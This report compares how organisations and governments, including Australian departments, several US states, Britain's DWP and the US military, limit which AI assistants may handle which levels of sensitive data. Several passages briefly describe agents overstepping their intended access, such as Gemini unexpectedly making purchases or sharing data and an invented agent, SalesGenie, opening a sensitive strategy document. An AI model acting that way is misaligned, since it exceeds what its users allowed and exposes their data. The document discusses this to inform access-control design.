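# Matching AI tool permissions to the sensitivity of users and data

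## What does it mean to tier access to an AI assistant?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Many assistants also search files and operate other software on the user's behalf. An organisation that lets its staff use one has to decide what they may put into it and what may come out. Many organisations sort their information into levels of sensitivity, approve each assistant up to a certain level, and take account of who is asking. A tier is one permitted combination of users, data levels and AI tools.

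Palo Alto University's *AI Usage by Data Classification*, for example, divides data into Public (course catalogues, campus maps), Private (budget details, research proposals) and Restricted (health records, grades, bank account numbers). Staff may use any assistant with Public data. They may put Private data only into assistants that the university provides under an agreement with the supplier, and Restricted data also requires approval and extra safeguards. Because the contract matters more than the brand, employees may not put Private data into a Claude account they pay for personally, but they may put it into Claude Team, which the university provides.

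A public AI tool is generally an assistant that is open to anyone and that staff use without a contract between its supplier and their organisation. A managed AI tool is one that the organisation has approved and provides through accounts it controls. Shadow AI is the use of tools or accounts for work that the organisation has not approved. Strict rules may cause some shadow AI through displacement, in which staff respond to a restriction by moving their AI use from the restricted channel to an unapproved one.

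### The path of a prompt

Suppose an employee pastes a customer contract into a public AI tool and types a request for a summary (the prompt). The tool sends both over the internet to the supplier's computers, where a language model, the system that generates text, writes the summary. The summary appears on the employee's screen within seconds, but the supplier may keep the contract for much longer.

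OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT, stores consumer content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons or has already detached it from the account. Authorised staff and contractors may read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, if the user has not opted out, to improve the models.

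The other way a supplier may use the text is to train models on it. OpenAI may train on individuals' content unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on business customers' content, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This split is common. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' data. (Amazon's written policies did not address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chat interface.) Such policies set out what a supplier reserves the right to do, but they cannot show how often a particular document is used in training or how often a model later repeats it to a stranger. Employers have worried about this kind of repetition.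 Amazon warned its staff after seeing ChatGPT answers that looked similar to internal data, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023). Resemblance is weak evidence, though, since a model can produce plausible corporate text without having seen the original.

Google offers the same assistant as both a public and a managed AI tool, which makes it easy to compare the two. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers personal accounts, and a separate Google page covers Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. The terms below are as of October 2026.

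| | Gemini app, personal account | Gemini app, Workspace account |
|---|---|---|
| Default storage of chats | 18 months | 18 months |
| Who sets the period | The user | The organisation's administrators |
| Training of Google's models | By default; the user can switch it off | Only with the customer's permission |
| Human review | Some chats, which Google then keeps for up to three years | Only with the customer's permission |

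The default storage period is the same, but the organisation gains a contractual limit on use, control over retention, and logs of what its staff do with the assistant. On a personal account, deleting a chat that a reviewer has already seen does not remove the reviewed copy.

A managed AI tool often searches the organisation's own files before it answers. Microsoft describes how this works in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. When a user types a prompt in Word, for example, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open and adds relevant passages to the prompt. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, returns the answer to Word and stores the exchange in the user's chat history. Limiting the search to what the user may open is usually called permission-filtered retrieval.

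The filter protects data only as well as the underlying file permissions do. Copilot can show users any organisational data they have permission to view, so Microsoft tells customers to make sure that the right people have the right access. For example, a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company years ago may have sat unnoticed in an obscure folder, but the first employee who asks the assistant about pay may get its contents.

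Managed AI tools can also let data out. If an organisation allows web search in Copilot's chat service, Microsoft sends a few words drawn from the prompt to its search engine Bing, without user identifiers but outside the boundary that protects the customer's office data. Connectors, which link an assistant to another company's file store, can expose more. In a 2026 comparison of its own product with rivals', which is not a neutral source, Microsoft says some connectors copy files into the outside supplier's store. Someone who has lost access to a file may still be able to reach the copy until the next synchronisation.

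Some AI systems, called agents, take actions through other software as well as answering questions. An agent with access to email can send a correct summary to the wrong person. Google tells personal users to supervise Gemini's tasks closely, because the assistant may unexpectedly make purchases or share data with third parties.

### Upstream and downstream violations

Information can therefore flow improperly in two directions. An upstream violation occurs when a user or agent sends an AI tool information that the rules bar from that tool. The employee who pasted the customer contract into a public AI tool committed an upstream violation if the employer classes contracts as confidential. A downstream violation occurs when an AI tool returns information that the user or agent is not authorised to see, as when a sales assistant asks about budgets and the tool returns a passage from a confidential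 personnel file.

Netskope, a security company that inspects its customers' network traffic, counts both upstream and downstream violations. Between June 2025 and July 2026, weekly violations at the typical organisation in its data rose from 44 to 69 upstream and from 12 to 31 downstream. Netskope attributes the downstream rise to the spread of connections between AI tools and internal data. Upstream violations still made up 87.52% of alerts and downstream ones 9.24%, according to IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double*. The two sets of figures imply different ratios, so the direction of change is more reliable than the proportions. The data cover only some of one vendor's customers, and an alert records a breach of a customer's own policy, whether or not it caused harm. Some of the rise could also come from customers inspecting more traffic.

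Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in use or in transit and blocks or reports transfers that break a rule.

### Level, clearance, role and need-to-know

Tiering access starts with data classification, which means sorting information into levels by the damage its disclosure would do, with handling rules for each level. A sensitivity label is a mark on a file or message that records its classification in a form software can read and act on. An AI tool's ceiling is the highest level of data the organisation has approved it to handle.

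People are graded as well. In US government usage, a clearance is a formal decision by an authorised office that a person may have access to a given level of classified information (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), according to the *clearance* entry from NIST, the US standards institute. To see specific information at that level, the person must also have a need-to-know. NIST's *need-to-know* entry, which takes its wording from a government glossary, defines this as a decision by whoever holds the information that the recipient requires it to carry out official duties. A shipping analyst with a Secret clearance, for example, has no claim to Secret files on missiles.

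Most firms have no clearances and rely on role-based access control, which *ARBITER* (2025) describes as the traditional method in enterprises. The organisation gives each user a predefined role, such as payroll officer, and the role determines which documents the user may open. A role roughly serves as both a clearance and a need-to-know decision, but it is coarser because everyone in the role gets the same access.

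### The permission test

These terms are enough to state the basic rule. An organisation should permit a use of an AI tool only if:

1. the user may see the data;
2. the tool's ceiling is at least the data's level; and
3. the organisation permits the purpose.

If the levels are numbered upward from 1, the ceiling condition is level(data) ≤ ceiling(tool). All three conditions must hold, and exceeding one by a margin does not make up for failing another.

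An invented firm has three data levels: 1 (public), 2 (internal) and 3 (restricted). It recognises three tools: a public AI tool with ceiling 1, a managed office assistant with ceiling 2, and a managed secure assistant with ceiling 3. A payroll officer may see data at all three levels, and a sales representative may see levels 1 and 2. For now, we assume that every purpose is legitimate.

| Data | User | Public AI tool (ceiling 1) | Office assistant (ceiling 2) | Secure assistant (ceiling 3) |
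|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product brochure (level 1) | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal price list (level 2) | Either | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salary file (level 3) | Payroll officer | No | No | Yes |
| Salary file (level 3) | Sales representative | No | No | No |

In the bottom right cell, the secure assistant's ceiling is high enough for the salary file, so the use passes on data. It fails on role because the sales representative may not see salaries. Approving a tool for restricted data does not determine which employees may use it to read that data.

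The user's role changes the answer in only one column here, and Palo Alto University's table has no role column. That is reasonable when the user supplies the data, because someone who pastes in a document already has it and is usually entitled to it. Role matters much more once the assistant searches for documents itself.

People can misuse data they are allowed to access. The payroll officer might open the salary file in the secure assistant to find out what a neighbour earns. That use is wrong even though the officer's role permits access and the file is within the assistant's sensitivity limit. Not every organisation checks purpose separately. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that at Australia's Department of Finance, the choice of tool depends on the data's classification, not the task. Some recent technical proposals do include purpose. *AGL-1* (2026), a design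 for governing AI in companies, would have the search system check whether the user or agent may use a document for the requested purpose, in addition to checking identity, role and data classification.

A system can narrow an agent's access to suit the purpose of each task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a separate classifier predicts from the user's request which permissions the task needs. An engineering agent asked to summarise one page of an internal wiki gets permission only to read the wiki, although its role would allow twelve other tools. The classifier relies on ordinary language, which an attacker can manipulate, so the scheme keeps the role as an outer limit that no task description can extend. Purpose is the hardest condition to automate because software has to infer what somebody is trying to do, whereas a file can be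 labelled with its sensitivity level and an account with its role.

### Why assistants strain older rules

The classifications and access controls that organisations used before AI assistants mostly governed one file or application at a time. An assistant can combine a hundred files in a single answer. Each file may be harmless on its own, but together they may reveal something sensitive, such as an unannounced merger, and no one has classified the combination. When an assistant paraphrases a labelled document in an email, the sensitivity label also does not automatically carry over, so the next reader may not know the material was confidential.

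Application-level permission also controls less when the application is an AI assistant. A payroll system has a known set of users and a known job, so deciding who may open it settles most questions about access. An assistant is useful for nearly every task, and in Netskope's data the share of staff using AI applications each week rose from 34% to 59% in the median organisation within a year. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* notes that suppliers often build AI into search engines and office software without telling users, so staff may not know they are using it.

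Agents act quickly and often inherit all of their user's permissions. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), Google's proposal for a new access system, illustrates the problem with an invented agent, SalesGenie, that is allowed to read sales reports. When SalesGenie tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document, the older check allows it because the agent and the user are both valid and both have access to sales reports. The mismatch appears only when the system compares the user's work, which covers financial-services accounts in one region, with the document's purpose, which is company-level financial reporting.

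In 2023 many employers responded to these risks by banning AI tools. Samsung banned generative AI tools that May after engineers uploaded internal code to ChatGPT. The company feared that data on outside servers would be hard to delete and might reach other users (The Japan Times, 2023). That October, a US executive order discouraged federal agencies from imposing broad bans and told them to limit access to specific services on the basis of specific risk assessments (Federal Register, 2023). A new administration had revoked the order by the end of January 2025, but the practice of grading access continued. In June 2026, after a pilot with 2,500 employees, Samsung's device division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026).

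## How do civilian governments decide which AI tool may see which information?

Most civilian governments decide by how sensitive the information is. They limit how sensitive the information entered into public AI tools can be, often set a higher limit for managed AI tools, and apply both limits to all staff regardless of job. The limits vary considerably between governments. An Australian official whose department follows the national guidance may paste a routine unpublished procedure into ChatGPT, but North Carolina forbids its employees to do so.

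### Australia opens public AI tools to routine information

Australian federal departments follow the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the security rules that the Department of Home Affairs publishes. Routine government information is OFFICIAL, and the levels above it are OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

The government's interim guidance took a cautious approach to public AI tools until October 2025, according to the law firm Mallesons' commentary *Not sensitive?*. The change began on 7 October, when the Department of Home Affairs issued an advisory, *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that lets departments use OFFICIAL information with generative AI. Six days later the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), or DTA, which advises departments on technology, announced accompanying guidance. Staff may enter OFFICIAL information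 into public AI tools if their department agrees. The DTA's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* bars them from entering personal information, other people's copyright material, or anything at OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above.

Home Affairs also restricts whose tools a department may offer. A product qualifies if its host is OpenAI, Anthropic or one of the 16 providers on a certified list, which includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon and several smaller Australian companies. For any other supplier, the department must first assess the risk of foreign ownership, control or influence. These criteria concern who might put pressure on a supplier and do not cover what the supplier may do with prompts. Free and business ChatGPT accounts therefore both qualify, even though by default OpenAI may train on data from free accounts but not from business accounts. Departments must still put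 each tool through their ordinary technology authorisation process, which may pick up the difference.

The DTA tells staff to assume that anything they enter into a public AI tool could become public. But OFFICIAL includes information that departments create in their everyday operations, and much of that was never meant for publication. Allowing staff to enter it makes sense only if the government accepts that some of it may get out and thinks the benefits are worth the risk. The government cites better productivity and practical experience with AI as benefits. The Australian Government guidance for agencies also asserts that restrictive policies drive staff to tools their employer doesn't oversee.

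Limiting an AI tool to public information may make it less useful to staff. The Attorney-General's Department allowed only information already in the public domain in its early experiments. Antony Spence, who leads IT support there, recalled that most staff lost interest because they could not use their own data, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. This is one official's recollection at a Google event that the reporter attended as Google's guest, but it is plausible because an assistant that is not allowed to see an office's documents can do little of the office's work.

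### One product with several ceilings

Australia's Department of Finance has more detailed rules. The limits below come from its guidance of March and April 2026, as IDM reported them.

| Tool and licence | Mode | Ceiling | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other public AI tools | Any | Non-sensitive OFFICIAL | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Any | Non-sensitive OFFICIAL | No |
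| Microsoft 365 Copilot, full licence | Web | Non-sensitive OFFICIAL | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, full licence | Work | PROTECTED, with a registered use case | After a privacy assessment and consultation |

In work mode, Copilot draws only on the Department of Finance's internal network, which holds staff emails, chats and files. In web mode, it can reach the internet. Staff who open Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser can switch between the two modes, according to an older version of the department's *Guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)*. An employee can therefore lower the highest classification of information allowed in Copilot from PROTECTED to OFFICIAL with one click, without changing licence or window.

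The lower ceiling is justified because the words that Copilot passes to a web search may include confidential data, as the WA Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot guidance for entities* (2025) warns its agencies. For example, if an official searches for a company's name together with "licence revocation", the query may reveal a pending decision even if nobody can tell who typed it. The rule's weakness is that it relies on a busy person noticing which mode is on.

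Finance treats Copilot Chat like a public AI tool, but the Attorney-General's Department lets staff use it, along with Google's NotebookLM, on information up to PROTECTED. Spence said that both products run in cloud space the department controls and are certified at that level "for us". The two departments may have configured Copilot Chat differently, or one may accept more risk. Either way, each department's limit applies only to the installation it has assessed.

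Staff learn very little from a list of approved brands about which information each tool may see. *OIA Response Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, lists the ministry's approved tools as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI. Anthropic is a company, and ChatGPT and Gemini come in both personal and business versions. The ministry sets the conditions of use in a separate policy.

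The Department of Finance also says staff must consult a supervisor before using AI with personal, protected or classified information, and must enter the use in a register if nobody has approved it. Some low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with information up to OFFICIAL, have standing approval. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, Finance refuses any use that still carries medium or high risk after safeguards. The procedure is still changing. In March, using personal information in Copilot required a registered use case, but the April draft instead requires staff to consult the privacy team.

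### PROTECTED information still lacks a common rule

The Home Affairs advisory covers information only up to OFFICIAL, although at least two departments already run assistants at PROTECTED. In the months after the advisory, Home Affairs said it was discussing policy for PROTECTED information with suppliers, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*. It then issued a new edition of the whole framework on 1 July 2026. The department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists training on AI use among the changes and mentions no AI rule for PROTECTED. A consultant's summary, Vikash's *ISM June 2026 changes* (2026), reports that the country's cyber-security agency added AI controls to its security manual in June. Technical controls alone do not give departments permission to use AI tools with PROTECTED information.

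The Department of Finance is building GovAI Chat, an assistant for the whole public service, but its rollout has been slower than planned. The department's *Introducing the APS AI Plan* described the app as designed for information up to PROTECTED. GovAI, the programme behind the app, had earlier planned to let up to 20,000 staff use it at that level in a trial from July 2026. But when GovAI announced that the trial would launch on 27 July, it limited the app to public and OFFICIAL information.

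PROTECTED use therefore appears to depend on each department's own security authorisation. This lets a department move quickly and fit the decision to its own systems, but two officials with the same clearance, the same document and the same Microsoft product may get opposite answers because they work in different departments.

### North Carolina treats a prompt as publication

North Carolina has four data levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. The NC Department of Information Technology's *Use of Publicly Available Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows employees to enter only Public data into AI tools that the state has not bought, licensed or managed. The department reasons that sharing information with such a tool is a public release, which may break privacy and data breach laws if the information is not public.

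Staff can apply this rule by asking whether the state would publish the document. State employees' pay is Public, so a salary file like the one the invented firm restricted earlier could go into a free chatbot. Work schedules, internal newsletters and draft press releases are Internal and could not. According to the state's table, most documents are Internal, so the rule keeps most of an agency's paperwork out of public AI tools.

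Comparing the entry of information into an AI tool with publication also overstates the exposure, because a supplier that stores a prompt has not made it public. The state is probably right to be cautious where a law treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, but for a staff newsletter the comparison exaggerates the harm.

The policy's one exception, an odd one, lets an employee enter existing state source code if the agency's chief information officer and security liaison approve first, even though source code is Confidential, two levels above the ceiling. The policy has no similar approval process for a newsletter.

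### Oregon puts conditions on restricted data

Oregon's data levels are 1 (Published), 2 (Limited), 3 (Restricted) and 4 (Critical). In September 2025 the state told agencies never to expose Level 3 or 4 data to generative AI (Woods, 2025, *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance*). Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Copilot General Usage Policy* replaced this ban in June 2026. Staff may now put Level 1 and 2 data into Microsoft Copilot, but they need specific permission from the state's central IT office for higher levels. Unlike Finance, Oregon sets the same data limits for Copilot Chat and the full Copilot licence.

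An agency that wants to use Level 3 data has to meet a long list of conditions, which the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) sets out. Several concern the system's design:

- The model must answer from the agency's own search index, without relying on unvetted outside content, and must not keep the data after the session.
- Only the data fields that the task needs may reach the model.
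- All traffic must stay on private networks, and the state's security and architecture teams must review the data flows.
- Test systems that hold Level 3 data need the same security as live ones.

The supplier must agree to zero data retention, processing each prompt in memory and storing nothing afterwards. It must also hold an outside certification, accept audits, report breaches within 24 hours and not train on the data. The agency must log every request and keep the logs on the state's systems, since the supplier may not store them. It must also run data loss prevention (DLP) software unless it gets a waiver, and document its safeguards against ten common security risks of language models.

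These conditions cover most of the path a prompt takes and are much stricter than a contractual promise not to train. The state says detailed specifications are still in development, so an agency cannot yet know exactly what it must build. The state has published no matching list for Level 4, although the Copilot policy does not rule out permission.

The ordinary Copilot rule covers only what a user types or attaches, but with the full licence Copilot also searches the employee's files and messages. A user can therefore follow the rule and still receive Level 3 material they didn't ask for. Oregon partly anticipates this by telling staff to report any case where Copilot uses information they did not expect it to access, but by then the violation has already happened.

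### The US Interior Department draws a boundary around the tool

The US Interior Department divides data into two categories, sensitive and non-sensitive. Its February 2026 memo, *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster), relies on a trust boundary, which it compares to a security fence around data. Staff may use sensitive data only with tools inside an approved boundary, but they may use non-sensitive data with public AI tools, including personal accounts. Like Finance, Interior separates Copilot-style work modes from web modes and bars sensitive data from web modes.

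Sensitive data here includes personal details, procurement material, advice given before a decision, and controlled unclassified information (CUI), which US agencies must safeguard. A month later, the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office issued a notice for the whole federal government. ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering CUI or classified information into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to environments without the necessary accreditation or protection.

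The word "otherwise" in the notice supports a narrow reading, in which a connection matters only if it leads somewhere that fails the standards for the data. A literal reading would rule out much of what Interior allows, because most business assistants run in a supplier's cloud and staff reach them over the internet. ISOO also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information without passing the user's information out, and notes that they are common in regulated settings, which fits the narrow reading better. ISOO leaves it to each agency's own IT, security and classification staff to assess each system, so agencies could still reach different answers about the same product.

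### Britain approves uses one by one

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits and pensions, bases approval more on how staff use an AI tool than on which tool they use. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, staff with a business need may use approved tools and any online AI tool they can reach from a work device. They need a governance board's approval before giving any AI tool personal data, unpublished DWP code, or information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. They also need approval if an approved use changes significantly, for example if they start to include personal data.

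Having a board review requests avoids treating approval of a product as approval for every use of it. It also takes more work, since the board has to consider requests that a fixed ceiling would settle at once.

### The rules side by side

| | Public AI tools | Managed AI tools | Does role matter? | Who can allow more? | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, federal guidance | OFFICIAL; no personal information | Each department decides | Yes, but without detail | Departments, for other suppliers | Recommended, with upload blockers and DLP |
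| Australia, Finance | Non-sensitive OFFICIAL; no personal information | PROTECTED, in Copilot's work mode only | Indirectly, through licences | Supervisors, the use-case register and the privacy team | Security and governance checks |
| North Carolina | Public, the lowest of four levels | Outside this policy | No | Agency IT chief and security liaison, for code | Agency AI committee |
| Oregon | None without state approval of the tool | Levels 1 and 2 of four, in Copilot | For Level 3 | Central IT office | Central IT office looks for unapproved use |
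| US Interior | Non-sensitive data | Sensitive data, inside an approved boundary | No | Not stated | IT and security staff |
| UK, DWP | Below OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE; no personal data or unpublished code | The same, without further approval | No | Governance boards | DWP may monitor its systems |

These governments would treat the same draft policy differently. In Australia, it may well be classified as OFFICIAL, in which case staff could use ChatGPT to tidy the wording. In North Carolina, it is classified as Internal, so staff may not enter it into ChatGPT. Interior would probably count it as advice that precedes a decision, which it treats as sensitive. At DWP, staff could enter it into an online AI tool unless it was marked SENSITIVE or contained personal data.

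Part of the difference comes from the classification schemes, which are older than the AI rules. North Carolina has a separate level for routine unpublished documents, so it can allow press releases in AI tools and exclude drafts. Australia's OFFICIAL level covers much of both, so a rule that only sets a maximum level cannot separate them. To let staff use AI on everyday work, Australia had to allow a wide range of documents or write exceptions, as it did for personal information.

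### Why data matters more than role

None of these governments publishes a separate limit on data sensitivity for each job. That is the right choice for public AI tools, because a security clearance is a judgement about the official, not the supplier. If an official with a TOP SECRET clearance pastes an OFFICIAL: Sensitive briefing into a free chatbot, the supplier receives the same text as it would from a trainee.

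The Australian Government guidance recommends that agencies base access to public AI tools on staff roles and clearance levels, but it does not specify whether a higher clearance should bring more access or less. An agency could give staff with higher clearances less access because people who handle sensitive files have more to leak by mistake, or more access if the vetting and training behind the clearance make them more careful. Two agencies could therefore follow the advice and adopt opposite rules.

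Elsewhere, an employee's role can affect their licence and training. At Finance, staff discuss with their managers whether their role justifies a full Copilot licence, the only licence that covers information up to PROTECTED. WaTech's *DATA 04 AI Policy* (2025) requires Washington State agencies to train employees according to their responsibilities and the categories of data they can access. In Britain, seniority does not seem to bring an exemption. The Home Office answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Jones, 2026) describes secure business tools for ministers, special advisers and officials together, although the parliamentary question asked about each group separately.

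Oregon's Level 3 conditions use role more directly. Agencies must align access with roles, review it regularly and grant it only to people who need the data. Role matters because a Level 3 assistant searches an internal index and does not depend on what the user supplies.

Sorting by data also has a practical weakness, because it works only if staff know the sensitivity level of what they are pasting. Interior tells staff to go by document markings or ask for guidance, and Oregon requires them to classify every input. Neither approach helps much with an unmarked email thread that combines a lunch plan, a tender price and a colleague's medical leave.

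Oregon has also changed how staff classify AI output. In 2025, they had to give it the same classification as the input. Since June 2026, they start from the input's level and then classify the output by its content. The newer rule is more accurate, because a summary may leave out the sensitive part, but it requires staff to make another judgement each time.

### Exceptions and monitoring

These governments rely on people's judgment mostly when handling exceptions. Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) sends exceptions to a central office, which reviews a form on each proposed higher-risk use. The Department of Finance has a register where staff can look up their own team's approved uses. A list the department released shows a staff grade and a date for each use. "Budget papers reference", for instance, is listed with a senior executive grade and 10 October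 2025. The grade presumably identifies who took responsibility for the use. Kansas ITEC's *AI Acceptable Use Policy* allows staff to enter sensitive data only if they meet all of a fixed set of conditions.

Central review should produce more consistent decisions, while local review should be faster. None of these governments' rules includes figures on how long approval takes or how often reviewers refuse requests, so it is hard to tell whether people who need an exception can usually get one.

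The monitoring rules are vaguer than the ceilings on data sensitivity. Australia recommends specific tools, including upload blockers, data loss prevention software and splash screens that show a warning before a site opens. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions may block an online AI tool until a user requests access, and it forbids any attempt to reach the Chinese assistant DeepSeek from its devices. North Carolina makes agency committees responsible for compliance but relies heavily on staff to report problems. It also requires staff to use their work email addresses when they register for public AI tools, for record-keeping. This links each account to an employee but does not give the state control of the account.

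In 2025, each Oregon agency had to monitor its own compliance. Under the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026), the central IT office now monitors AI use across state agencies to find unapproved tools, although agencies remain accountable for their employees.

Monitoring is hardest when AI is added to software that an organisation has already approved. Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Artificial Intelligence* treats such a feature as a change in risk that needs review before use, but exempts basic functions such as predictive text. The European Parliament reportedly blocked built-in AI features in February 2026. With the features blocked, staff don't have to notice that a familiar button now sends a document to a language model. But they also can't use the features on a public brochure, which is the kind of blanket restriction that data levels were supposed to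 replace.

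## How do militaries separate AI tools by classification?

Militaries separate AI tools mainly by network. They keep classified information on computers with no ordinary connection to the internet and approve software for each network separately, so the highest classification an AI tool may handle depends on which network it runs on. A US officer, for example, reads a Secret file on a Secret network and cannot open the public ChatGPT website there. By contrast, an official at Australia's Department of Finance can change the highest classification Copilot may handle by switching modes.

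The US military's everyday network, NIPR, is unclassified. Its Secret network is SIPRNet, and Top Secret information has its own networks. Someone who works at several levels may need a separate computer for each.

Under this arrangement, much of the permission check happens before anyone types a prompt. The military checks a person's clearance before giving them an account on a classified network, and it checks the highest classification an AI tool is approved to handle before installing it there. Need-to-know remains a separate decision. People can read a fact on one screen and type it into another, so the services still have to tell staff to keep classified information out of unclassified assistants.

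Separation is expensive because the military has to install, secure and update a copy of the language model on each network and find computing power for it. It is also easier to move information to a more highly classified network than to a less classified one. A Secret system may hold an unclassified manual, but somebody has to review an answer written there before it can be moved to an unclassified computer.

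NATO is buying the same kind of separation. In November 2025, its Communications and Information Agency and Google Cloud announced a contract to give the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland an air-gapped cloud, which runs on hardware with no connection to the public internet. A hosting contract alone does not show which assistants NATO staff may use at each classification level.

### What an Impact Level certifies

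The US Defense Department grades cloud services, including AI tools, by Impact Level (IL). IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI) that doesn't need the stronger protection of IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. IL6 covers Secret data. (IL1 and IL3 no longer exist.) Officials also use the term IL7 for a level above these, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

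A system also needs an authority to operate, a formal decision by a responsible official that its security is good enough for its intended use. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) sets out what lay behind that decision for NIPRGPT, an assistant that the Air Force ran on the unclassified network:

- The system encrypted each user's workspace and kept it private unless the user shared it.
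- Users logged in with more than one form of identification, and the system logged their interactions for audit.
- The assistant could not reach any system outside the boundaries that the department had authorised.
- A certified Defense Department "red team", which plays the part of an attacker, tested both the infrastructure and the language models.
- A separate defence cybersecurity service watched for threats and responded to incidents.

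Commercial models go through similar checks. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information (CUI) began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it launched on 31 August. A former defence official told the outlet that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out.

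ChatGPT Mil runs separately from the commercial product. OpenAI told Military Times that data on the military platform stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models. Staff may therefore use controlled unclassified information (CUI) in ChatGPT Mil but not on the ordinary ChatGPT website.

These checks address who can access the assistant, whether data can leave it and whether investigators can trace what happened. They do not ensure that its answers are correct, and the Air Force told NIPRGPT users that they were responsible for validating them. An IL5 tool is also not automatically authorised for every document that needs IL5 protection, and the services add restrictions of their own.

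### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024. It had 80,000 users after three months and eventually 700,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025.

In its FAQ, cleared for release that July, the Air Force said NIPRGPT was authorised at IL5 and complied with all the relevant security requirements. The same month, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, praised NIPRGPT as a training tool but told Breaking Defense (2025) that "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and some sensitive contract data. The Air Force barred personal information from NIPRGPT, so the Army may have doubted that users would obey the ban, or wanted a tool that could safely hold such data.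 The Army also had its own assistant, CamoGPT. An authority to operate from one service did not oblige another to allow the tool on its network.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the War Department, replaced NIPRGPT with GenAI.mil, a single platform for all the services. It launched the platform on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government and certified its tools for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Impact Level 5 (IL5) (War Department, 2025). The launch was so abrupt that when a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether it was a hacking attempt, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

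NIPRGPT is no longer available. The advocacy group SOAA reports in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* that it closed on 31 December. Three weeks later the Marine Corps still described it as "in the process of sunsetting", and unofficial guides have since copied the phrase.

The Navy went furthest in requiring the new platform. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 28 January 2026 ordered every Navy organisation and command to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI capability they used or planned, on both classified and unclassified systems, and the Navy would then start merging them. A single platform is easier to secure and monitor than dozens of local ones, but a weakness in it would affect far more people.

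On 31 August the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both accredited at IL5. It had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the two sides disagreed over the contract, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic wanted terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026. As with Australia's list of approved hosts, a supplier's relationship with the government can determine whether its tool is used, regardless of how well the tool protects data.

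GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by February 2026, according to DefenseScoop. By the end of August it had more than 1.7 million, out of a workforce of over 3 million, according to MeriTalk. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The earlier figures count everyone who had ever used the platform, so they are not directly comparable with the weekly one. The growth also reflects an instruction from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told every member of the department to log in and use the platform immediately, so the totals cannot show how many people would have chosen to use it.

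### A CUI platform that refuses some CUI

The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message signed on 21 January, authorises GenAI.mil for all Marines, civilians and contractors on government equipment. It approves the platform for controlled unclassified information but not for personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified information.

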